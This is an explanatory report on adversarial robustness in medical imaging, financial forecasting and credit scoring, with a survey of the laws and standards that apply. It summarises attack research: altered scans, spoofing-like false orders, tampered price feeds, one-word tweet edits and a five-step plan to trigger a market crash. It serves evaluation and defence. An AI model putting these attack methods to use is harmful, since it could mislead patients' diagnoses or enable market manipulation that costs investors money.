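The example still shows how much the lost accuracy could matter. If the ordinary model finds 90% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy, it produces 450 correct alarms and 9,950 false ones. If the robust model clears only 84.1% of the healthy, false alarms rise to about 15,820, and the chance that someone with a positive result is ill falls from 4.3% to 2.8%. If it instead lost 5.9 points of sensitivity (the share of ill people it finds), it would miss about 30 more of the 500 ill people.

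Suppose attackers altered ten of the 100,000 scans and the robust model resisted every attack. There would then be 587 extra false alarms for each attack prevented, and some of them would lead to biopsies. A hospital might accept that if the attacks would otherwise kill people, but it would be a poor trade if they only led to a few false insurance claims.

### Scanners that differ by accident

A hospital's images will vary even if nobody attacks it. Scanners age, manufacturers use different settings, and laboratories stain tissue in different shades. Unlike adversarial noise, these differences aren't designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Bortsova and colleagues used a one-step attack to create adversarial noise for eye images, then shuffled the noise across pixels. The AUC was 0.86 without noise, 0.85 with the shuffled noise and 0.44 with the unshuffled noise.

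A model that fails under attack may therefore cope perfectly well with a noisy scanner. The reverse inference is safer. Let $S$ be a set of possible changes and $P$ any distribution of accidental changes within that set. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\,L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The average loss from accidental changes to an image can't exceed the worst loss in $S$ if those changes stay within $S$, so if the worst case is acceptable, so is every scanner whose differences stay within $S$. But $S$ is hard to choose. A new scanner may change the contrast of the whole image by far more than 8/255, which puts it outside the usual set even though a doctor can read the image easily.

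Calivá and colleagues argue for worst-case testing even when there is no attacker. They studied networks that reconstruct MRI scans from fewer measurements than usual, which shortens the time in the scanner. Such a network can erase a lesion before any doctor or classifier sees the scan. Ordinary training improves the average result, but a rare lesion may hardly affect the average, and missing it can do serious harm.

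The team searched for small features, each ten connected pixels, that a network would fail to reconstruct. For each scan they tried 11 random shapes at random places and kept the one the network reconstructed worst. With a quarter of the usual measurements, they found a feature that a standard network failed to reconstruct 88.9% of the time. After they trained the network on such features, that rate fell to 3.4%. A common score for the quality of the whole image changed only from 0.7213 to 0.7192, so anyone relying on it would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

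The gains on real lesions were much smaller. A radiologist who looked at the new reconstructions saw only slight improvements. For this network, the average error around cartilage damage and other real abnormalities fell when the scanner took only an eighth of the measurements, but rose otherwise. A second network showed the opposite pattern. Training it on lesions marked by the radiologist worked better on real lesions, but did nothing to stop the artificial features from disappearing.

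Worst-case training helps most when the changes it makes to images resemble ones that occur in practice. Calivá and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chen and others that used an adversarial search to add realistic brightness variations to heart scans, which made the network better at outlining parts of the image. A developer could do the same with blur, contrast or staining, using measurements from real scanners to set the limits. This would prepare the model for images from the worst scanner it is likely to be used with, and for attacks that imitate those images.

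### Testing a medical claim

A developer who says that a diagnostic model is robust should be able to show results for each of the following:

1. **Access path.** Name the attacker, the stage at which he changes the image, and the file format he has to use. Run the attack on the stored file, so that rounding, compression and resizing have their normal effect. Test attackers who know the model fully and attackers who have only public networks and data.
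2. **Several sites.** Use patients from hospitals and scanners that supplied no training data. Report results with and without an attack at each site, so that a weakness at a new hospital doesn't get mistaken for the effect of an attack.
3. **Lesions and patients.** Count missed lesions by type and size, and check that the model found the right place. Give sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the clinic will use, next to those of an ordinary model. The mammogram study with 62 malignant breasts included only four architectural distortions, a subtle sign of cancer, so even a fairly large test can say almost nothing about some lesions.
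4. **Clinicians.** Have doctors diagnose patients with the model's answer in front of them, using both altered and unaltered images, and with realistic numbers of each. Asking whether a picture looks fake, as Zhou and colleagues did, answers a different question. The 720-examination study offers a useful design for accidental changes, because ten radiologists read the same cases with different amounts of blur.
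5. **Image integrity.** Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. The test should alter images after capture and measure how many the hospital catches, including those with a tumour added or removed. It should also try to replace the stored hash, and check that routine processing doesn't cause constant alarms. A hash can't reveal a patch on the lens or a scanner that was already compromised, so the developer needs separate tests for those.

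## Can image robustness support a claim about financial forecasting?

Driving and medical systems use images, so a robust image classifier could become part of them. Most financial forecasting models take in prices, orders, company accounts or text, and many return a number, such as tomorrow's share price. Partly because of these differences, CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence for claims about forecasting than for claims about driving or medicine.

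The usual attack on an image classifier raises the loss for the correct class, so the attacker has to know that class. He can see that a photograph shows a cat, but nobody knows the right answer to a forecast when the model makes it. Suppose a model predicts the direction of a share price correctly 60% of the time, and an attacker reverses some of its predictions at random. About 40% of the reversals will correct a mistake. To benefit, the attacker has to aim for a particular prediction, such as a rise when he has shares to sell.

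Forecasts can also change what they predict. If many funds sell because their models predict a fall in price, the price may fall as a result. Those predictions would count as correct in a measure of robust accuracy, even if an attacker caused them.

### The same ε means different things

The CIFAR-10 limit on pixel changes, 8/255 or about 3.1% of the pixel range, is usually faint in a picture. The same percentage change in a $100 share is about $3, which any trader would notice.

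Researchers often rescale each input by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values are spread. A budget of 0.1 then allows a change of up to a tenth of a standard deviation. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of $50,000, this budget lets an applicant misstate his income by up to $5,000. It may also allow a small change to his credit bureau record, which he can't edit.

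The CIFAR-10 attack doesn't correspond to a change in prices, even when a model reads prices as images. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 paper by Cohen, Balch and Veloso on trading with image classifiers. For example, if a chart is 32 pixels high and shows a $10 price range as black dots on a white background, each row of pixels covers about 31 cents. A price change of that size moves a dot by one row, which changes two pixels by 255 steps each. The CIFAR-10 attack changes every pixel by up to 8 steps. No price change can do that, so someone would have to edit the image file.

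### What an attack costs

An attacker can reach a financial model in several ways, with very different costs.

| Action | Main costs | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Place or cancel orders | Capital, fees, losses if someone accepts an order meant only to mislead | The exchange and market regulators |
| Publish false news | Almost nothing for a post, more for taking over a trusted account | The platform, the supposed source, other traders |
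| Alter a data feed | Breaking into a broker or its connection to the trader | The broker, or a trader who compares several feeds |
| Misstate a loan application | False documents, risk of prosecution | The lender, using credit-bureau records and proof of income |

An attacker who wants to make money needs the gain to exceed all these costs. Suppose he buys $N$ shares, places false buy orders so that trading programs predict a rise, and sells to those programs. His expected profit is roughly

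$$\Pi = N(qm - s) - F - L - D,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the attack works and $m$ is how far the price then rises. The spread $s$ is the gap between the best selling and buying prices, which he pays because he buys at the higher price and sells at the lower one. $F$ is the fees, $L$ the expected loss from false orders that other traders accept, and $D$ the expected cost of getting caught.

Suppose an attacker trades 10,000 shares at about $10, with a spread of 1 cent and a 40% chance of raising the price by 3 cents. The first term is then 10,000 × (0.4 × $0.03 − $0.01) = $20. If fees are $10 and the expected loss on false orders is $20, the attacker loses $10 on average, before any penalty.

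If the price rises by 5 cents instead, he makes $70 before penalties with the same false orders. If he instead buys 100,000 shares and such a large purchase raises his average buying price by 2 cents, the first term becomes 100,000 × ($0.02 − $0.01 − $0.02) = −$1,000. These invented figures show why a norm is a poor limit, since the false orders change the model's input by the same amount whether or not the trade is profitable.

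### False orders in a replayed market

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell a share at each price. Anyone with a trading account can add to it, and other traders' programs read new orders almost at once. In this respect, an attacker has an easier job than someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, because no camera or bad weather can distort the change before it reaches the model.

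Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order books from September and October 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Every hundredth of a second, they averaged the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. From one minute of these averages, their models predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. An attacker could add whole numbers of shares at the listed prices. A simple market simulation kept each added order in the book until a trade took place at the same price.

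In the first attack, the attacker knew the model, the whole minute of data and the correct answer. For Ford stock, the attack cut one neural network's accuracy from 36.56% to 7.22%. The attacker needed about $24,000 in capital on average, and the added orders made up 0.4% of the shares on the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.44 percentage points. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them were traded, so adding even one share was a relatively large change.

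The attack cost less than $1 on average, excluding fees, mainly because other traders rarely accepted the attacker's orders within a minute. But this average includes both gains and losses, and the attacker still needs the capital to cover his orders in case someone accepts them.

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is unrealistic, since nobody knows the next minute of trading in advance. They therefore also computed fixed sequences of orders that an attacker could prepare beforehand and use against a model they hadn't seen. The best sequence designed on one Ford network used orders amounting to 0.8% of the book. It made another Ford network give the chosen wrong answer in 40.46% of the cases tested, all of which that network had predicted correctly before the attack.

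This second attack is the closest experiment here to something a trader could do. But it took place in a replay, where the other traders' recorded orders stayed the same whatever the attacker did. The models were also only 34% to 37% accurate, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. A model this inaccurate may change its answer easily, and a fund might never trade on it. The experiment didn't measure whether the false predictions led to trades or made the attacker any money.

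The computed orders resemble spoofing, a real form of market manipulation. A spoofer places orders that give a false impression of supply or demand, often intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. The United States banned the practice in 2010. One sequence computed to make a model predict a fall consisted of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Human spoofers worked out such tricks without gradients, but optimisation might let an attacker use a smaller share of the order book. In one test, penalising large orders cut the attacker's share from 3.8% to 0.9%, while the number of fooled predictions fell only from 157 to 123, out of 341.

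### Altering the data instead of the market

An attacker who controls a trader's data feed can change the prices that the trader's model receives without buying or selling anything. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) consider a dishonest broker, someone who hacks a broker's systems, and someone who intercepts the feed.

They trained three neural networks on minute-by-minute prices of large American companies from late 2017. Each network used 25 minutes of data to predict whether a price would be higher or lower five minutes later, and was right about two-thirds of the time. The attack used three days of trading in January 2018 to prepare one fixed pattern, then added it to data from the following six weeks. The pattern changed prices by about 0.02%, or 2 cents on a $100 share, which is less than a hundredth of the 3.1% change above.

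With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although prices rose in only half of the test cases. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The pattern worked less well in a week of sharp market falls, so an attack prepared in calm conditions may fail in turbulent ones. Patterns designed on one network usually worked on the others too, but all three networks processed the prices with the same code, and a competitor's system might use different code.

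Only someone who already controls a data feed could carry out the attack in a market, and the experiment used recorded data. The altered prices would appear only on the victim's computer. If the victim's program placed a buy order, the victim would pay the real market price, so the attacker would need another trade to profit from the mistake. Nehemya and colleagues didn't measure that profit.

Criminals with access to other people's brokerage accounts have had simpler options than attacking a forecasting model. In a "hack, pump and dump" scheme, they buy a cheap share, use those accounts to push up its price, and then sell, without needing to know whether anyone uses such a model.

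A trader could compare prices from several brokers and ignore any that don't match. This fits Raff and colleagues' advice to look for cheaper controls before making a model robust. But extra price feeds cost money, and even feeds that no one has tampered with can differ because of delays and technical faults, so a strict comparison would sometimes reject good data.

### False news and altered tweets

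In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The false report wiped $136 billion off the stock market in 60 seconds, according to Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*. The fall was brief. Xie and colleagues point out that this wasn't an adversarial example, since the report was an ordinary lie that people could believe too.

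Their own attack is much subtler. The attacker reposts a real tweet about a company with one word changed, for instance replacing "filled" with "exercised" in "details expected to be filled in". The original tweet stays in the data because a Twitter user can't edit other people's posts. They tested three models that predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day, using tweets and prices for 88 shares from 2014 to 2016.

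The best attack reversed between 16.4% and 19.7% of the predictions tested, depending on the model. Random word changes reversed between 4.5% and 11.9%, so some of the effect comes from the models' general fragility. In a simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 and followed one model's predictions had $7,500 left after about two years without an attack and $4,300 with it. Since the strategy lost a quarter of the money even without an attack, a fund would have little reason to use it.

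Anyone can post a tweet, but other parts of the experiment needed information that an attacker wouldn't have. The researchers used the model's gradients and attacked only predictions that had turned out to be correct, which an attacker couldn't have identified on the day of the tweet. The dataset also leaves out days when a share moved by about half a percent or less, and nobody can identify those days in advance. The result shows a weakness in three models on one dataset, but it is much weaker evidence of how much money an attacker could take from a fund.

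A fund can wait for a second source before trading on a report, which might have helped against the Associated Press hoax. But the delay would cost it some of the profit from reacting quickly to true news.

### Could false signals crash a market?

Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, argue that a hostile state or large company could use adversarial examples to start a crash. Their plan goes like this:

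1. Train a forecasting model on public data, as a substitute for the private models that investment firms use.
2. Estimate how much it would cost to move the price of each share slightly, and choose the shares that are cheap enough to move.
3. Calculate small changes to those prices that make the substitute predict a steep fall in a stock index.
4. Buy and sell the chosen shares until their real prices match the calculated ones, adjusting the plan as the market moves.
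5. Rely on the firms' own models to make the same prediction. The firms then sell, prices fall, and the fall leads to more sales.

Hofweber et al. ran no experiment, and they accept that the chance of success is hard to estimate. Their case rests partly on studies by Goldblum et al. and Nehemya et al., but neither study tested the difficult parts of this plan. In Nehemya et al., the attacker changed a copy of the prices, which costs nothing per share once the attacker controls the data feed. Changing the real share prices of even a few companies means trading against everyone who thinks the new prices are wrong. The attacker in Goldblum et al. did place orders, but to influence a ten-second forecast for the same share.

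The plan also works only if many firms use models with the same weakness, act on the same forecast at about the same time, and hold enough shares for their sales to matter. Hofweber and colleagues reply that an attacker can keep trying until conditions are favourable, and that a state might accept heavy losses to damage an enemy's economy. They are right that an attacker may not be seeking profit, so the profit equation doesn't limit every attacker. But an attacker is still limited by his capital, and each failed attempt costs money and leaves a record of his trades.

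Their most useful point is that if the models predict a fall and it then happens, forecast accuracy alone would not reveal anything wrong. Investigators would have to find the small coordinated trades that came before the fall.

### Credit scoring and fraud detection

Many papers on robustness in finance study credit scoring or fraud detection rather than markets. Credit scoring estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, and fraud detection estimates whether a transaction is genuine. Their inputs are usually tables of facts about a person or payment. Results on these tasks can't show that a model of share prices is robust, although this research has produced better methods for describing what an attacker can change.

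Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network that predicts loan defaults. With a budget of 0.05 on rescaled inputs, PGD lowered its AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. The expected loss on the loans rose by about 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default times the amount at risk times the share of that amount the lender wouldn't recover. If the probabilities come from the attacked model, as seems likely, the 5% is a change in the model's estimate, not money that a lender lost.

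The attack also pushed each prediction towards the wrong answer, so it made reliable borrowers look risky as well as making risky ones look safe. Few reliable applicants would alter their forms to get rejected, so the experiment doesn't show what a real applicant could achieve. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack only from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the loss. This is too small to support the description of the recovery as substantial in the abstract, although the predicted probabilities did match actual default rates more closely.

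An attack on a table also has to produce a possible record. For a loan of $P$ at a monthly interest rate $r$ over $t$ months, the monthly instalment has to be

$$\text{instalment} = P\,\frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}.$$

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack changes only the instalment, to $300, a simple check will reject the application before it reaches the model.

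Running an ordinary attack and discarding the impossible records can make a vulnerable model look almost perfectly safe to a lender. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested this method on data from Lending Club, an American loan company. On average, only 3.7 of the altered records both changed the prediction and obeyed the rules. The researchers then corrected the instalment after every step and let the attack change only the fields that they judged a borrower could influence. The number rose to 2,832.3, roughly a tenth of the loans in the test set.

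Limits on what an attacker can change sometimes help the defender a great deal. On a set of online payments, an attack that kept categories such as card type valid succeeded 93.7 times on average, but only 4.3 times when it also couldn't change fields outside the customer's control. Zeng and colleagues add that their budget of 0.1 doesn't measure what an attack costs, and that future tests should measure that cost in money.

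*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a public ranking of models for tabular data, similar to RobustBench. Its only financial dataset also comes from Lending Club. The attack can change what borrowers control, and any record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack. The table shows the accuracy of five kinds of neural network before and after the attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
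|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 7.9% | 73.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 0.0% | 69.5% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 2.4% | 65.5% → 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% → 53.6% | 15.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Adversarial training helped two networks a lot, helped a third slightly and made the other two much worse. The accuracies seem to cover only loans that borrowers failed to repay, because a network that approved everyone would then score exactly 0%. A network could therefore improve its score by rejecting more people, including good borrowers, so a lender would also need to know how many good borrowers the network rejected.

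### What can transfer from image research?

Developers can keep the structure of adversarial training and replace the set of permitted changes. For a forecasting model, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(x),\;C(a)\le B} L\big(f_\theta(x\oplus a),\,y_a\big)\right].$$

Here $a$ is a series of actions, such as placing and cancelling orders, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains those that the market allows in situation $x$. Their cost in dollars, $C(a)$, can't exceed the attacker's budget $B$. The model receives $x\oplus a$, the data after the actions take effect, and $y_a$ is the outcome that follows. On CIFAR-10, $a$ is a change to the pixels, $C(a)$ is its ℓ∞ norm, $B$ is 8/255, and $y_a$ never changes.

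Finding $y_a$ is the hardest part, because the developer has to estimate what would have happened to the price if someone had placed extra orders. Goldblum and colleagues' market simulation is a start. An attack can use gradients through the simulation, much as PGD uses gradients through an image classifier.

Adversarial training may also protect only against the attacks it includes, as is often the case with images. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports large improvements for loan models when tested on the kind of attack used in training. Training on cruder random corruption helped less and transferred less to other attacks.

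According to Goldblum and colleagues, profitable price models are typically only a few percentage points better than simple guesses. Losing as much clean accuracy as the most robust CIFAR-10 models do could eliminate a trading model's whole advantage.

Nehemya and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained a model on altered prices. Its accuracy on normal data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The attacker still got the prediction he wanted about 70% of the time, down from over 90%. They conclude that adversarial training doesn't suit trading. One retraining method is too little evidence for such a general conclusion, but a fund would want much better results before accepting that loss of accuracy.

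### Testing a forecasting claim

A developer who claims that a forecasting model is robust should first list the actions an attacker could take and what each one requires. For orders, the list should include the capital, the fees, the minimum price steps and the delay before an order reaches the exchange. For news and data feeds, it should include the accounts or systems the attacker must control. The tester should then simulate attackers, both with and without knowledge of the model, who choose among these actions without using future prices.

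Replaying recorded markets is a sensible next step, with test dates that come after all the training data and include both calm and turbulent periods. Large models pre-trained on many time series need particular care because their training data may already contain the test prices. A replay can show whether an attack changes the forecast and whether the trading program then places an order, but not how other traders would respond.

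To test an attack that uses false orders, the developer needs a simulated market with trading programs that react to those orders and to each other. The result will depend on how the programs behave, so the developer should check that ordinary trades move the simulated price about as much as they move the real one, and repeat the test with different kinds of traders. The attacker's own purchases and sales also have to move the simulated price. A live test with false orders would be spoofing, so most of this testing has to happen in simulation.

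The results should be in money. One figure is the attacker's profit after all his costs, and another is how much less the fund earns with the attack than without it:

$$\Delta = \Pi_{\text{fund, no attack}} - \Pi_{\text{fund, attack}}.$$

An evaluation needs to measure both the attacker's gain or loss and the victim's loss, because a saboteur may be willing to lose $1,000 to cost a rival $10,000. The developer should report the worst cases as well as the average, and compare the robust model's earnings with an ordinary model's on the same days, with and without attacks.

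Finally, the test should include the fund's trading limits, since they can restrict the damage even when the model fails. Suppose a program may hold at most 5,000 shares and must stop for the day once it has lost $1,000. If each successful attack costs it 5 cents a share on a full position, it loses $250 per attack and stops after the fourth. A more robust model would reach that limit less often, but the most it could lose to such attacks in a day would still be $1,000. A competitor might attack just to make the program stop, so the developer should also count the profit the fund misses while the program is off.

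## What do laws and standards require?

The law does not require most of the tests proposed above for cars, diagnostic models and trading programs. A company that sells such systems faces binding laws, official guidance on what regulators expect, and technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a customer demands them. Many of these documents require some protection against attacks, but few mention adversarial examples, and none discussed here sets a minimum robust accuracy.

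### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the only binding rule in this comparison that names adversarial examples. It requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The official text (European Commission, *Article 15*) covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

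Machine-learning researchers usually call both kinds of resilience "robustness". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for instance, distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns unintended changes in the data. Article 15 of the Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so a developer may be able to rely partly on monitoring queries or checking who submits images, not only on a more robust model.

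In medicine, the phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not cover one of the likelier attackers, a dermatologist who adds noise to his own patients' photographs. He is authorised to submit pictures, though not to falsify them.

Article 15 does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or pass mark. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the robustness and cybersecurity they tested. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

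No developer has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Article 15.

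One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for drafting them. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Until the standards on robustness and cybersecurity are ready, "appropriate" has no agreed technical meaning.

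Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type until it significantly changes the design. A diagnostic program launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption could discourage improvements if replacing a classifier with an adversarially trained one counts as a significant change.

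The Omnibus also refers to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. High-risk systems that meet certain conditions in that law count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Under the EU's recitals, this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements, so an ordinary software security check shouldn't be enough by itself. Medical devices and cars have their own security rules and fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so of the systems discussed here, this route would mainly help credit-scoring software.

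### Which of the three domains does the Act reach?

The European Commission describes two routes to high-risk status. One is for products, or their safety components, that are covered by the laws in Annex I and need an independent assessment. The other is for the uses listed in Annex III.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cover most **medical imaging** classifiers. Section A of the Act's Annex I lists the EU's medical device laws, so the duties apply directly to high-risk devices. A diagnostic classifier is high-risk if a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, has to review it. Most diagnostic software needs such a review.

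**Driving** is mostly outside Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, because the Act's *Annex I* lists vehicle laws in Section B and the article doesn't apply directly to products covered by that section. The vehicle laws are supposed to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws, including *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) on vehicle safety. Requirements similar to those in Article 15 may therefore apply to cars later, through vehicle approval.

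The Act covers only some uses in **finance**. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the relevant part of Annex III, lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not list share-price forecasting or automated trading. The Act therefore covers a model that scores personal loans, but not one that scores loans to companies or looks for fraudulent payments.

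Some uses don't clearly fall inside or outside the high-risk categories. Finlayson and colleagues imagined an insurer that pays for surgery only if a classifier's output confirms that it is necessary. That decision is neither a diagnosis for the patient's benefit nor the pricing of a policy, so a private insurer's classifier might not be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples to help with classification, but the Commission issued them for comment in May and they aren't binding.

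How the Act applies to medical devices could also change. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties, possibly including those in Article 15, because a product law already gives equal protection. Separately, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the device laws and the Annex I list. The Omnibus has already moved machinery from Section A to Section B. If medical devices also moved to Section B, Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly.

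### General standards on robustness

NIST AI 100-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised in March 2025, is a voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning and possible defences. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which they happen. Adversarial examples come under "evasion". A developer can use the guide to check whether a threat model omits any attackers, but it doesn't prescribe a test that a product must pass.

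ISO/IEC 24029 is more specific about measurement. Part 1, from 2021, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated range. Certified robustness is a proof of this kind. The developer still has to choose the range, and a proof for pixel changes of up to 1/255 doesn't cover the larger changes that a poster makes to an image.

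### Driving

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must have a system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test whether their protections work. An annex lists threats such as false messages sent to the car. It doesn't list misleading road signs, but manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that aren't listed.

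ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes how to do such a risk assessment. Engineers identify what needs protection, describe possible attacks, and rate the harm and feasibility of each one. They can judge feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge and access that an attack needs. By those criteria, a copied speed-limit sign is a much easier attack than a computed pattern. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to think about attacks in this way.

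ISO 21448 (2022) covers cars that work as designed but still behave dangerously, for example because the camera can't read a faded sign. It includes foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes deliberate attacks. Dirt on a stop sign therefore falls under ISO 21448, while stickers designed to fool the camera fall under ISO/SAE 21434. The car has to cope with both, so the teams applying the two standards would benefit from sharing their test signs. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on the safety of AI components in vehicles but sets no pass mark for robustness to attacks.

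UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane-keeping since 2021 and relies on Regulation 155 for cybersecurity. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. It would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so this one could not become binding before 2027.

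The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own cars. Regulation 155 therefore didn't apply to the American versions of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many diagnostic programs before they go on sale. Its premarket cybersecurity guidance, finalized in 2023 and later updated, recommends a threat model, a security risk assessment and tests that include attempts to break in. The guidance isn't binding, but federal law requires makers of connected devices to include cybersecurity information in their applications.

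In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA lists model evasion as a threat, along with corrupted training data and stolen models. The agency asks developers to explain how they deal with such threats where relevant, but it does not specify which attack to run or how much accuracy a device may lose.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to set out the IT security measures that users need. It doesn't mention adversarial examples. Under the current timetable, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require manufacturers to address them from August 2028.

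These rules mostly govern the manufacturer, while the person who alters a scan may work for the clinic that bought the software. The manufacturer can build in a check for altered files, but the clinic has to switch it on and decide who may bypass it.

### Finance

For 15 years, American bank supervisors' main guidance on models was a letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the same change for them in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

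The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* doesn't mention deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs. It suggests testing models on data they weren't fitted to and on data from later periods, comparing forecasts with outcomes, and having independent experts challenge the design. Those experts could simulate an attack, but the guidance doesn't suggest it.

It is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a neural network that forecasts share prices but not a trading agent built on a language model. It also doesn't cover hedge funds' models, because hedge funds aren't banks.

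EU law is stricter about automated trading. Under the financial markets directive MiFID II and its detailed rules, an investment firm must test its algorithms, set limits on their orders and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Every year it must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This tests capacity, and false orders like those in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments would be far too small to strain it.

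The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. They must test important computer systems every year. Normally every three years, selected firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. Such a test could include tampering with a price feed, as in the scenario Nehemya and colleagues studied, but DORA doesn't specifically require it.

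Market abuse law targets the attacker. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders and false reports that give misleading signals about a share's supply, demand or price. The prohibition applies whether a person or a model is misled, and whether or not the attacker used gradients. Trading venues and firms must also monitor for suspicious orders and report them. These rules raise the expected penalty for an attack, but they are not evidence of how well a forecasting model resists one.

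### The rules compared

| Instrument | What it covers | Deliberate changes to inputs | Test or threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Names adversarial examples | None | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | Main subject | None | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Methods can cover them | Methods, no pass mark | Voluntary |
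| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Covered if the risk is relevant | Testing required, no pass mark | Binding in the EU |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security engineering for vehicles | Through the risk assessment | None for robustness | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault or attack | Excluded | None for attacks | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles | Mostly left to security standards | None for attacks | Voluntary |
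| UN automated driving regulation | Automated vehicles | Cybersecurity rules apply alongside it | Safety case and tests | In force no earlier than 2027 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Medical device security | Through the threat model | Security testing, no robustness score | Guidance, backed partly by law |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Devices that use AI | Names model evasion | None | Draft of January 2025 |
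| EU Medical Device Regulation | Medical devices, including software | General security duty | None for attacks | Binding |
| SR 26-2 | Models at large US banks | Not mentioned | None | Guidance; replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 |
| MiFID II and its detailed rules | Automated trading | Indirectly, through controls | Twice the peak load | Binding |
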